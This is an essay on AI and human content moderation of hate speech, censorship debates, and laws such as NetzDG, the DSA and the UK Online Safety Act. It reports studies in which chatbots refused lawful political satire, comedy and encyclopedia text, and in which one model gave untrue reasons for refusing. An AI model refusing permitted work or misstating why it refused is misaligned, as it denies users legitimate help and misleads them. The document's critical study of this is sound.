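Finally, developers can put a filter around the finished model. WildGuard, for example, classifies each exchange by whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) points out that such filters developed from social media moderation, which has a history of wrongly flagging text by and about marginalised groups.

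These filters look for more than hate speech. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a script from each of 3,309 episode synopses, drawn from 100 popular television shows, and ran the scripts through OpenAI's filter. It flagged 18.6 percent of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2 percent of GPT-4's. It also flagged 69 percent of 81 real scripts, including half of those from shows rated TV-PG, which suggests parental guidance for young children.

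Many of these flags were for violence, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. The audit is therefore good evidence that a filter can flag mainstream entertainment, but weak evidence about hate speech.

A flag did not necessarily stop the user from getting a script. In late 2023 ChatGPT wrote out its whole answer, then left it alone, added an orange warning or hid it behind a red notice. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API received the text whether or not the filter flagged it. But counting flags misses cases where the model itself refuses to write anything. Such refusals were frequent enough in the team's early attempts that they led to the audit.

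In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who tried writing with chatbots described limits on what the chatbots would produce. One who writes dark material said a chatbot would not write any because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Another argued that writers don't need this protection, since they can discard a bad joke.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on newer filters. It tests four training-data filters, including C4's word list, and three chatbot filters (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge) on web sentences. The table shows how often each filter flagged sentences mentioning different groups.

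| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one training-data filter flagged. Of 257,210 sentences that none of those filters flagged, the chatbot filters flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 percent.

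The gaps between groups are consistent across filters from different developers, but they don't prove that the filters were wrong. Sentences mentioning women or transgender people may come from pornographic sites more often, and nobody matched the sentences for content. The chatbot filters' decisions also matched C4's list, which is mostly sexual words, much more closely than a list of slurs. Much of the gaps may therefore come from rules about sex rather than hate.

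Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 percent of those that the chatbot filters flagged. This figure isn't an error rate for ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and they asked whether to remove each one from training data, not whether a chatbot should write it. The students would have kept one advertisement for call girls, for example, because deleting it might make sex workers less visible. Still, some of the flags are hard to defend, such as the one on a sentence that described a drag queen as a compelling character and compared her to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

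### Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia

A flag on a web sentence doesn't show how a chatbot will answer a question. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots' responses more directly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, including gun policy, religion and subjects that China censors. They also ran the passages through OpenAI's filter, and repeated the whole test every two weeks.

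Refusal and flagging rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots are becoming steadily more restrictive, though repeating an encyclopedia is an easy test.

The repeated tests also revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills in early September. Texas legislators were then passing a bill about mailing such pills, but the timing alone doesn't show that the bill caused the change. A user whose request was refused couldn't have known that the same request had worked a month earlier.

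### Protest flyers and limericks

Models refused much more often when asked for political criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes the Board's March 2026 test of ten commercial models from six companies. The Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

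On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones, but the rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
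| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Based on the averages, the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45 percent of requests about permissive countries and 65 percent of the rest. Two models refused nothing, so a chatbot can evidently be capable without refusing such requests.

Some of the models' explanations for refusing were untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said it could not make one about "any other political leader" either, but it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from an Australian internet address and Thai law doesn't apply to a protest in Brisbane.

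A developer could defend some of these refusals as concern for the user. The flyer request said that a protest was taking place in the country concerned, where handing out such a flyer might lead to prison. As this defence would predict, most models refused flyers more often than limericks. The models' opinions also suggest caution more than sympathy for the governments. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in a restrictive country, it advised against doing so, but it often also said there were no good reasons to protest against them. Still, users can judge the risk of prison for themselves, so a model could warn them instead of refusing.

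Restrictive laws can't fully explain the refusals, since Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The Board suggests that training data, later training and company policy may all contribute. A study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence what models write about China (Fortune, 2026). The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Board's findings but got no immediate reply, according to PBS.

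In the test, some widely used models refused to help with political criticism that was lawful where the user was, and refused more often when the target was a government that punishes critics. International human-rights law gives such criticism especially strong protection. This pattern did not hold for every political request. For both groups of countries, models refused 41 percent of the Board's requests for opinions and more than 90 percent of its requests for material justifying or satirising violence.

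The Oversight Board's study doesn't directly test hate-speech filters. Criticising a king or a ruling party doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic, so a filter that followed an ordinary definition of hate speech shouldn't block it. The Board also switched off the additional safety filters that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offer, so those filters can't have caused the refusals. Measuring their effect would require sending the same requests with the filters on and off, including some with lawful but contentious remarks about religion, immigration and sex.

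## Is removal by a private platform censorship?

Some people use "censorship" only for suppression by a government. Others use it for suppression by anyone powerful enough to cut a speaker off from an audience. When Facebook wrongly removes a lawful post, it censors the user in the wider sense, but in the narrower sense only if it is acting for a government.

### Only the state can censor

Masnick (2026), in *Trust & safety stories*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, puts the narrow view bluntly: only governments, and people working at their behest, can censor. As an argument, it runs like this:

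1. Censorship is the suppression of speech by the state or by someone acting for it.
2. A private platform that removes a post is choosing what to carry, which is part of its own freedom of speech and association.
3. Its removals are therefore not censorship, even if they are mistaken or unfair.

The strongest legal support for the claim that platforms have their own speech rights is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The case concerned laws restricting moderation by large platforms, which Florida and Texas passed in 2021. The Texas law prohibited platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint.

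Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage to newspapers and parades. The Court had earlier held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a gay and lesbian group. In Kagan's view, a platform also combines other people's speech into its own product, and it keeps its right to exclude a few posts even if it accepts nearly all the others. Texas wanted to correct what its officials saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that it is not a government's job to "un-bias" private speech. Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas*, goes further and calls the state laws themselves censorship.

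The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling, because the lower courts had looked mainly at the big feeds and not at everything else the laws might cover. It suggested that delivering direct messages may involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, so a state might have more power to regulate it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court had once let a state require a shopping centre to admit students with pamphlets and petitions. The EFF explains that the shopping centre, unlike a curated feed, was not expressing anything by deciding whom to let in.

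EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* argues that a majority of the justices clearly protected only the removal or demotion of posts that break a platform's own rules. Even on that reading, the decision protects most removals of hate speech.

It is less clear what happens when software makes the choice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts qualify. *Machine Manipulation*, an article in a Colorado law review, argues that AI differs significantly from all earlier editorial practice. The comparison with a newspaper editor seems sound for a platform that writes detailed rules and checks that its model follows them. It is weaker for a site that installs a model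 and accepts its default standard for hate speech, which can differ greatly from another model's.

### A few companies own the public square

The broad view starts from what speakers and audiences lose:

1. Free speech is valuable partly because it lets people reach an audience and hear one another.
2. A few companies control the places where much public debate happens.
3. When one of them wrongly removes a post, the speaker and the audience can lose much of what they would lose if a government had suppressed it.
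4. These companies' errors therefore matter in the way that censorship does.

In *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media*, Fitzhenry (2024) sums up the complaint: "The modern public square is private." The worry extends beyond conservatives. In *Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms*, Cobbe observes that several companies now mediate private messages as well as public posts.

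The comparison with government has limits, because a state can fine or imprison speakers and ban their words throughout its territory, while Facebook can only exclude speakers and their words from its own services. The broad view also goes too far if it treats every removal as censorship, as Elon Musk seemed to when he called content moderation "a propaganda word for censorship". Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, points out that a platform that applied American constitutional law to its users would soon be overrun with spam and pornography.

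Most people also don't seem to want platforms to carry everything. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Respondents widely supported some action, from a warning label to suspending the author's account, though less so in the United States than elsewhere. Whether the post attacked someone's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation made little difference. But the post was deliberately extreme, so the results are weak evidence of how people would judge the removal of a borderline or harmless post.

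The two views conflict less than their supporters suggest. The narrow view is mainly about whether the state may overrule a platform, and the broad view is mainly about whether anyone should object to what the platform did. A newspaper has every right to reject a good article for a bad reason, but its readers are still entitled to complain. Similarly, Facebook can be within its rights when it deletes a drag queen's joke and still do something wrong.

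### A small forum, a dominant network and a shared detector

Suppose a gardening forum deletes every post about immigration. Its members can easily discuss immigration elsewhere, and most probably came for the gardening, so there is little to object to on either view. Florida and Texas evidently thought size mattered, since Florida's law applied only to platforms with annual revenue above $100 million or more than 100 million monthly users, and the Texas law only to those with more than 50 million. But a forum can be dominant without millions of users. If a town discusses its politics in one online group, the group's owner has a good deal of power over a candidate for the local council.

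Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion users. On the narrow view, their size doesn't matter, because a popular newspaper has the same rights as an obscure one. The broad view is most persuasive for platforms this large, because a banned user can open an account on another network but can't bring their audience with them.

Both views are about companies that host speech, so neither fits a detector shared by many sites well. The company that supplies the detector may host no speech itself, and the sites that buy its classifications can have a large combined effect even if none of them is dominant.

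Suppose three sites each wrongly block 10 percent of harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur. If their detectors make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all three block a particular post is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three use the same detector with the same threshold, the chance is one in ten. Each site's error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared detector, a hundred times as many harmless posts are blocked on all three sites. Real detectors fall somewhere in between, because developers often train them on similar data.

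A supplier can reduce this effect by letting each site choose its own threshold. Douek describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, did so with a tool that finds known images of child sexual abuse. This works less well for hate speech, because a detector may give a friendly greeting in African American English a higher score than a polite insult, and then no threshold will remove the insult without also removing the greeting.

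Each site freely chose its supplier, as defenders of the narrow view can still point out, but a site owner who has never tested the detector on reclaimed slurs has not really decided to exclude them.

### Blocking a post before anyone sees it

Moderation can restrict speech even if every post a platform blocks breaks its rules. The platform might still make everyone wait for a program to approve their posts, frighten people into silence, or enforce rules that nobody can read.

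Lawyers call an order that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, as opposed to a penalty imposed afterwards. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, explains that European law can permit such orders but requires particularly careful scrutiny because they endanger free expression. An upload filter has a similar effect because it checks every post and blocks some before anyone else can read them. Emma Llansó, an American digital-rights advocate, argued in a 2020 commentary that better AI will not remove this problem, because accuracy is only part of it.

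Readers can protest when a post they have seen disappears, but they usually don't know about a post that was held back before publication. Its author has to persuade someone to release it, and by then the conversation may have moved on. If the comment platform Coral holds a reply to breaking news until a moderator arrives the next morning, the reply has little value by then, even if the moderator approves it.

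The comparison with prior restraint is only partly convincing. Newspapers have always chosen which readers' letters to print, and few people consider that a threat to liberty. But a rejected letter-writer could try another newspaper, and someone whose post is blocked has a harder time finding an alternative when the filter belongs to a dominant network or many sites share it. The comparison is stronger still if a government requires the filter.

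The line between blocking a post and deleting it later is also less clear than the legal term implies. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, said in 2019 that more than three quarters of the videos YouTube removed by machine had never been viewed. For the people who uploaded them, deleting those videos must have had almost the same effect as blocking them.

### What people decide not to say

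A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech for fear of the consequences, often because they aren't sure what is prohibited. The effect could be a larger loss than all mistaken removals combined, since one ban can make thousands of onlookers more cautious, or it could be quite small. A platform's statistics can't show which is true because they don't include posts that people decided not to write.

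There is good evidence that threats silence people. Masnick describes a July 2026 ruling by an American judge on a government policy of denying visas to foreigners who had worked on content moderation or studied disinformation. One British academic in the United States said in a sworn statement that the policy had made her censor her own writing and talks. Another researcher stayed away from a conference in Berlin because they feared they wouldn't be allowed back into the country. But these people were afraid of a government that could detain and deport them. Someone who might lose a Facebook comment has much less to fear, so the case supports the general idea of a chilling effect but doesn't show how large the effect is on social media.

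Jigsaw's study with McClatchy is more relevant, because many users reworded their comments after a warning. But it doesn't show whether they removed an insult, as intended, or gave up something worth saying. A better experiment would show warnings to a random selection of users and have independent readers compare the drafts with the final posts. It would also need to track all the users for some months to see whether those who were warned wrote less.

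Douek is sceptical of confident claims on either side. She points out that arguments about chilling effects rest on assumptions about behaviour that lawyers formed long before algorithms determined who sees what, and that researchers now have data to test those assumptions. Abuse can also silence its targets, as Jigsaw's team concluded before building Perspective. An experiment that measured only the caution of people who had been warned would miss this effect.

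### Rules that nobody can know in advance

Human-rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear and public in advance. Douek thinks platforms should meet the same standard. Facebook did not make its Community Standards public until 2018, and it still relies on some guidance that users can't read, such as the presumption about ambiguous accusations that decided the Oversight Board's German case.

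This kind of arbitrariness is a different wrong from a mistaken removal. Even when a moderator applies a secret rule perfectly, the user has had no chance to obey it, argue against it or post somewhere else. Arbitrariness also differs from a chilling effect, because it harms people who spoke without fear.

Detectors make it harder for users to know what will be removed, even when the written rules are public. Users can't learn from those rules that the word "gay" will raise a comment's score, or that a site changed its threshold last week. Under policy as prompt, the platform can show users the exact instructions it gave the model, which is an improvement. But two models can interpret the same policy differently, so users would also need to know which model the platform was using.

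Platforms have a fair reason to hide technical details such as the scoring threshold, since a spammer who knows it can write messages that score just below it. But this is a poor reason to hide whether people may accuse immigrants of crimes, because honest users need to know that at least as much as bigots do.

### Judging the system instead of the post

Douek, a legal scholar, argues that it is a mistake to pursue any of these complaints one post at a time. At the end of 2020, Facebook was acting on about 1.1 million pieces of content a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. At that scale, she writes, mistakes are certain, and anyone can find examples of both excessive and insufficient enforcement. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop profiteering. Its software then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements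 still got through. Neither example shows whether Facebook was too strict or too lenient overall.

Douek proposes two tests for a moderation system. One is probability. Since a platform can't avoid errors, it should decide which kind it prefers, publish its error rates and defend them. American free-speech law has long allowed a great deal of harmful speech to avoid punishing lawful speech. She thinks a platform may reasonably strike a different balance.

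A simple calculation shows what the choice involves, though Douek doesn't offer a formula. The table uses the imaginary site from the start, with its 500 hateful comments and 9,500 harmless ones. Each wrongly flagged comment adds one penalty point, and the number of points for a missed hateful comment varies by column.

| Threshold | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Missed comment costs 1 | Missed comment costs 5 | Missed comment costs 10 |
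|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,200 | **1,450** |
| 0.7 | 150 | 285 | 435 | **1,035** | 1,785 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 38 | **338** | 1,538 | 3,038 |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. The highest threshold is best for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, and the lowest is best for someone who thinks a missed hateful comment is ten times worse. Both would use the same detector, so they disagree only about how bad each error is.

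The other test is proportionality, which courts in many countries use to decide whether a restriction on a right is justified. The platform has to state the purpose of its rule and the interests it has weighed. The rule must serve that purpose, restrict speech no more than necessary and do no more harm than the purpose justifies. Douek argues that platforms should use milder options than removal, such as warning screens, where they are enough. Users also deserve more protection against losing an account than against getting a label.

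This is a better way to compare moderation systems than swapping anecdotes. It also requires critics who object to a platform's false positives to say how much more hate speech they would accept in exchange for fewer of them. But the tests depend on honestly reported error rates, which platforms seldom provide. Douek also leaves open how broad a category to assess, which matters because a rule could look proportionate for hate speech in general and still be indefensible for reclaimed slurs.

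### What the wronged speaker gets

Even if a platform publishes its error rates, defends them well and wrongly deletes only one harmless post in 10,000, that is little comfort to the person who wrote the deleted post. Rights belong to individuals, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that weighing a right against the general good amounts to denying it.

Douek's 2021 article partly answers this objection by saying that accepting errors means giving people a way to challenge them. The objection is more damaging to *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), in which Douek calls individual review "accountability theatre" and wants regulators to concentrate on decisions that platforms make long before any single case.

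The legal scholar Klonick (2023), replying in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, accepts that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but argues that they are part of the system and that treating them as an alternative to reform puts hard-won protections at risk. Verfassungsblog (2024) lists reasons other than accuracy for keeping people involved, including explaining decisions and protecting the dignity of those affected.

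Klonick has the stronger argument here. An audit can reveal that a detector flags African American English too often, which no single appeal would show, but it doesn't restore anyone's post. Still, Douek is right that a platform could grant every deserving appeal and keep making the same mistake.

A legal right to redress can also conflict with the platform's own freedom of speech. Florida's law required a "thorough rationale" within seven days of a removal, and the Texas law required an explanation and a decision on any appeal within 14 days. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be so burdensome that it would probably chill the platforms' speech. Another thought the platforms could simply expand their existing complaint systems. The Supreme Court left the disagreement unresolved and told the lower courts to decide, for each service the laws cover, whether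 having to explain removals would unduly burden the platform's expression.

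## What changes when governments require or run the monitoring?

Florida and Texas wanted platforms to remove less, but most governments that regulate moderation want them to remove more, and some penalise a platform for what its users write. These penalties can suppress lawful speech without banning any of it, because the platform decides what to delete and loses little by deleting too much.

Jack Balkin, an American legal scholar, calls this collateral censorship. In *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), he says it occurs when the state makes one private party liable for the speech of another, and the first party has the power to block the second. Even people who think only the state can censor have reason to object, since the state's threat of liability prompts the deletion.

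This problem predates the internet. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who had stocked an obscene novel. It did so because the law didn't require proof that he knew what was in the book. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would sell only books he had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

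### When in doubt, delete

Suppose someone posts "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" in a country where the remark is probably lawful. The platform estimates a 2 percent chance that a court would rule it illegal. Suppose also that leaving up an illegal post costs the platform €1,000 on average in fines and legal fees, and deleting a lawful one costs it 10 cents in lost advertising.

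- Expected cost of leaving the post up: 0.02 × €1,000 = €20
- Expected cost of deleting it: 0.98 × €0.10 = about €0.10

The platform deletes the post even though it is 98 percent sure the post is lawful. It doesn't ask a lawyer, because an hour of advice costs far more than 10 cents.

If leaving up an illegal post costs F and deleting a lawful one costs D, deletion is cheaper whenever the probability that a post is illegal exceeds D / (D + F). F is €1,000 throughout the table.

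| Cost to the platform of deleting a lawful post | It deletes if the chance of illegality exceeds |
|---|---|
| €0.10 | 0.01% |
| €10 | 1% |
| €100 | 9% |
| €1,000 | 50% |

The speaker and the audience also lose something when a lawful post disappears, but the platform doesn't consider their loss. A law can reduce over-moderation by making wrongful deletion more expensive for platforms, for example through appeals, or by fining them only for persistent failures.

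In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a €320 award against the news site Delfi over about 20 abusive and threatening comments by readers. Delfi used a word filter and had deleted the comments on the day the victim complained, but the Court thought it should have removed them sooner, without waiting for a complaint. Two dissenting judges quoted Balkin's definition and warned that sites would respond by censoring their users.

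### Germany's NetzDG

The German Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018 and covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. It listed about 20 existing speech crimes, including incitement to hatred and insult, and created no new ones. Networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and generally had seven days for harder cases. The maximum fine for a company was €50 million.

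Under NetzDG, a network's duty to remove a post began with a complaint, so the law didn't require detectors. But a short deadline and a large volume of complaints gave companies a reason to automate. The original law also had few safeguards for speakers. It set no penalty for deleting lawful posts, and users gained a right to have a decision reviewed only when the law was amended in 2021.

In the first half of 2018, YouTube reported removing about 27 percent of some 215,000 items that people had complained about, and Twitter about 11 percent of some 265,000. This is evidence against the crudest version of the collateral-censorship argument, that networks delete everything people complain about, though many of the complaints may have been baseless. The reports also leave out posts that networks deleted under their own rules before anyone complained. The finding that nearly all deleted comments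 in Germany were legal doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows who deleted them.

The networks may have shown restraint partly because the real value of F was low. The German authorities aimed fines at systematic failures, not at single mistakes such as leaving up a particular post. They fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints and Telegram about €5 million in 2022, mainly for lacking a proper way for users to complain.

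In 2020 France's parliament passed a harsher law, the Avia law, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and threatened a fine for each failure. The Constitutional Council struck down the requirement before it took effect. It reasoned that the short deadline, the lack of review by a judge and the penalty for even a first failure would encourage platforms to delete whatever users reported, whether or not it was illegal.

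### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all platforms in the European Union since February 2024, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May. The DSA does not define hate speech but covers whatever is illegal under EU law or the law of a member state, so the remark about immigrants could be illegal in one country and lawful in another.

Anyone can notify a platform of a post they think is illegal. The platform must decide promptly and carefully, but it has no fixed deadline. It can become liable if it ignores a notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination. This rule gives platforms some protection when they leave up doubtful posts, which are the ones most at risk from collateral censorship. Notices from certain organisations, called trusted flaggers, get priority, but the platform still decides.

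Facebook, TikTok, X, YouTube and others also promised, under a voluntary code, to review at least two thirds of hate-speech notices from selected monitoring groups within 24 hours. They can keep this promise without agreeing with the notices. The European Commission incorporated the code into the DSA framework in January 2025.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

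Governments are not allowed to require platforms to monitor everything users post, though platforms may choose to. A platform that uses software to restrict a post must tell the post's author that it did, and software alone must not decide a complaint. The platform must also give its reasons, handle complaints for free and allow access to an outside dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send baseless notices.

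These protections are much better than those NetzDG originally offered, although some may be weak in practice. Facebook and Instagram decided half of users' complaints about restrictions within an hour, so the required human supervision can't always have been very thorough. The duty to reduce risks is also vague. A company that wants to reassure a regulator can easily count the hateful posts it deleted, but it has no comparable figure for the lawful speech it protected.

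### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in 2023, and its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Services must assess the risk that people will use them for certain crimes, including stirring up racial or religious hatred. They must use proportionate systems to keep users from encountering content that amounts to one of these crimes, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

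Stirring up religious hatred is a crime in England and Wales only if the words are threatening and the speaker intends to stir up hatred. In a criminal court, prosecutors must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Act, a platform has to treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of the crime, including the intent. The platform may therefore have to remove a post even if no jury would convict its author.

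Under the Act, companies are expected to use software, and Ofcom can in its codes of practice recommend automated detection for public posts but not for private messages. Its strongest power, to order a company to use a particular accredited technology, covers terrorism and child sexual abuse but not hate speech.

But services must also have "particular regard" to freedom of expression and let users complain about wrongful removals. The largest services will have to give adults optional filters for legal content that is abusive or incites hatred. Filters are much milder than deletion because a reader who dislikes their mistakes can turn them off. Parliament chose this approach after the government dropped an earlier plan to regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults.

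### When the police are watching

Police can use hate-speech detectors to study trends or to look for suspects. HateLab, a research group at Cardiff University, developed a dashboard with the UK's National Online Hate Crime Hub, a police unit, to show where and when online hate is rising. If the dashboard misclassifies a joke as abuse, it slightly overstates the amount of hate. In Germany, the security-technology agency ZITiS led KISTRA, a research project on using AI to help investigators find criminal hate posts. A false positive in such a system could draw police attention to an innocent person.

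Governments can also require platforms to report suspects. The 2021 amendment to NetzDG required networks to report certain suspected crimes, along with user data, to the federal police. Google and Meta sued, and a court in Cologne ruled in 2022 that the central provision conflicted with EU law. The DSA has a narrower reporting requirement, which covers suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

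Police attention can deter lawful speech even without a prosecution. In 2019 an officer from Humberside Police contacted Harry Miller, a former policeman, about his tweets on transgender issues, which the force had recorded as a "non-crime hate incident" after a complaint. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the national guidance behind such records interfered disproportionately with free expression. The case involved no software, but a police force that linked an automated detector to this kind of record-keeping could produce far more records.

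### Screening visa holders

In the United States, the current administration has used software to review what foreigners post online. The most detailed account is the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the UAW, CWA and AFT. These unions represent car workers, communications workers and teachers, and have many foreign members at universities. The complaint's claims are allegations, but it draws on official statements and sworn testimony.

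The unions describe the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which includes AI-assisted reviews of the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Homeland Security staff look for disfavoured posts and send some reports to the State Department, which can revoke a visa or declare the person deportable. Consular officers must also check the social media of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa. Since December 2025, they have had to do the same for applicants for H-1B visas, which many technology workers use.

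According to the unions, the programme targets "hostile attitudes" towards American culture and institutions, criticism of Israel and remarks making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. These criteria differ from an ordinary definition of hate speech. The unions add that the lead drafter of the definition of antisemitism the government relies on has repeatedly objected to its use to punish political speech.

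A detector's errors also add up when it screens people rather than single posts. If a program wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a student with 500 harmless posts has a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^500). If each of the estimated 1.5 million foreign students in the country had that many harmless posts, nearly 600,000 of them would be falsely flagged. Officers would presumably check the flags before acting, but checking that many would be a large task.

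The government's lawyers describe much more limited monitoring in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026). They cite a March 2025 State Department cable that allows consular officers to revoke a visa only on specific information that makes its holder legally ineligible, not on mere suspicion. The immigration service reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, far fewer than millions, though it is only one of the agencies involved. The lawyers also cite a presidential order meant to protect Americans from foreigners who plan terrorism, threaten national security or "espouse hateful ideology".

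Their main legal argument is that the unions have no right to sue. They say the unions have not identified any member who faces a credible, imminent threat, and that challenges to deportation belong in the immigration courts. In January 2026, an appeals court had accepted a similar jurisdictional argument in the case of pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled on 1 October 2026 that the unions' case could proceed, according to EFF (2026), which represents them. The ruling does not establish that the screening is unlawful, and the screening has not stopped.

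On 28 August, a federal judge in California went further, ruling for *The Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, and holding that the government had violated the Constitution (Sheyner, 2026, *Judge sides with The Stanford Daily, rules federal government violated constitution*). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), which brought the case, says this is the first decision to rule directly on the two provisions Secretary of State Marco Rubio used to try to deport Khalil and the student Rümeysa Öztürk for their speech. Other district courts don't have to follow the decision. The government's power to punish visa holders for their opinions is now in serious doubt, but courts have largely not tested its power to read their public posts.

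### Washington against Brussels

The American government accuses Europe of censorship while its own officials check visa holders for hateful ideology. A student who deletes her posts for fear of deportation has been silenced at least as effectively as one whose post Facebook removes, even if, as the government could argue, deciding which foreigners to admit is different from regulating what citizens may say.

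The US government objects to the DSA partly because a platform that changes its worldwide rules to satisfy the European Commission also restricts Americans, whose speech the First Amendment would protect from their own government. In July 2025 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published documents from a Commission workshop for platforms. One exercise treated "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The phrase accompanied an image of a woman in a headscarf labelled a terrorist, which makes the classification more understandable. But the phrase is also a common political slogan, and a detector trained on such examples could easily learn to flag it even in harmless contexts.

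The Commission replies that the DSA doesn't tell platforms which lawful opinions to remove, that it protects free expression, and that Europe has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. Officials have also said that platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions under their own terms. But if a company tightened its terms to avoid a fine, the resulting deletions would be collateral censorship and would still count toward that figure.

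In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, rejects the American accusation. He writes that there is no European censorship and no discrimination against particular viewpoints. He sees the European rules as a response to more than a decade in which far-right parties and Russian proxies used social media to stir up hatred of migrants and minorities. His denial of censorship goes too far as a description of every European speech law, given convictions such as the one in *Féret v. Belgium*, but he is right that the DSA itself bans no opinion.

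The dispute became more personal in December 2025. The Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, which have nothing to do with how much hate speech X removes. Rubio nevertheless called it "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". Later that month he barred five people from the country, accusing them of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American views:

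- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Elon Musk in a 2024 letter about penalties for illegal content on X
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents hate and disinformation and urges advertisers to act
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse get posts removed

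Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, and a court had to issue an emergency order to prevent his detention.

### The July 2026 ruling

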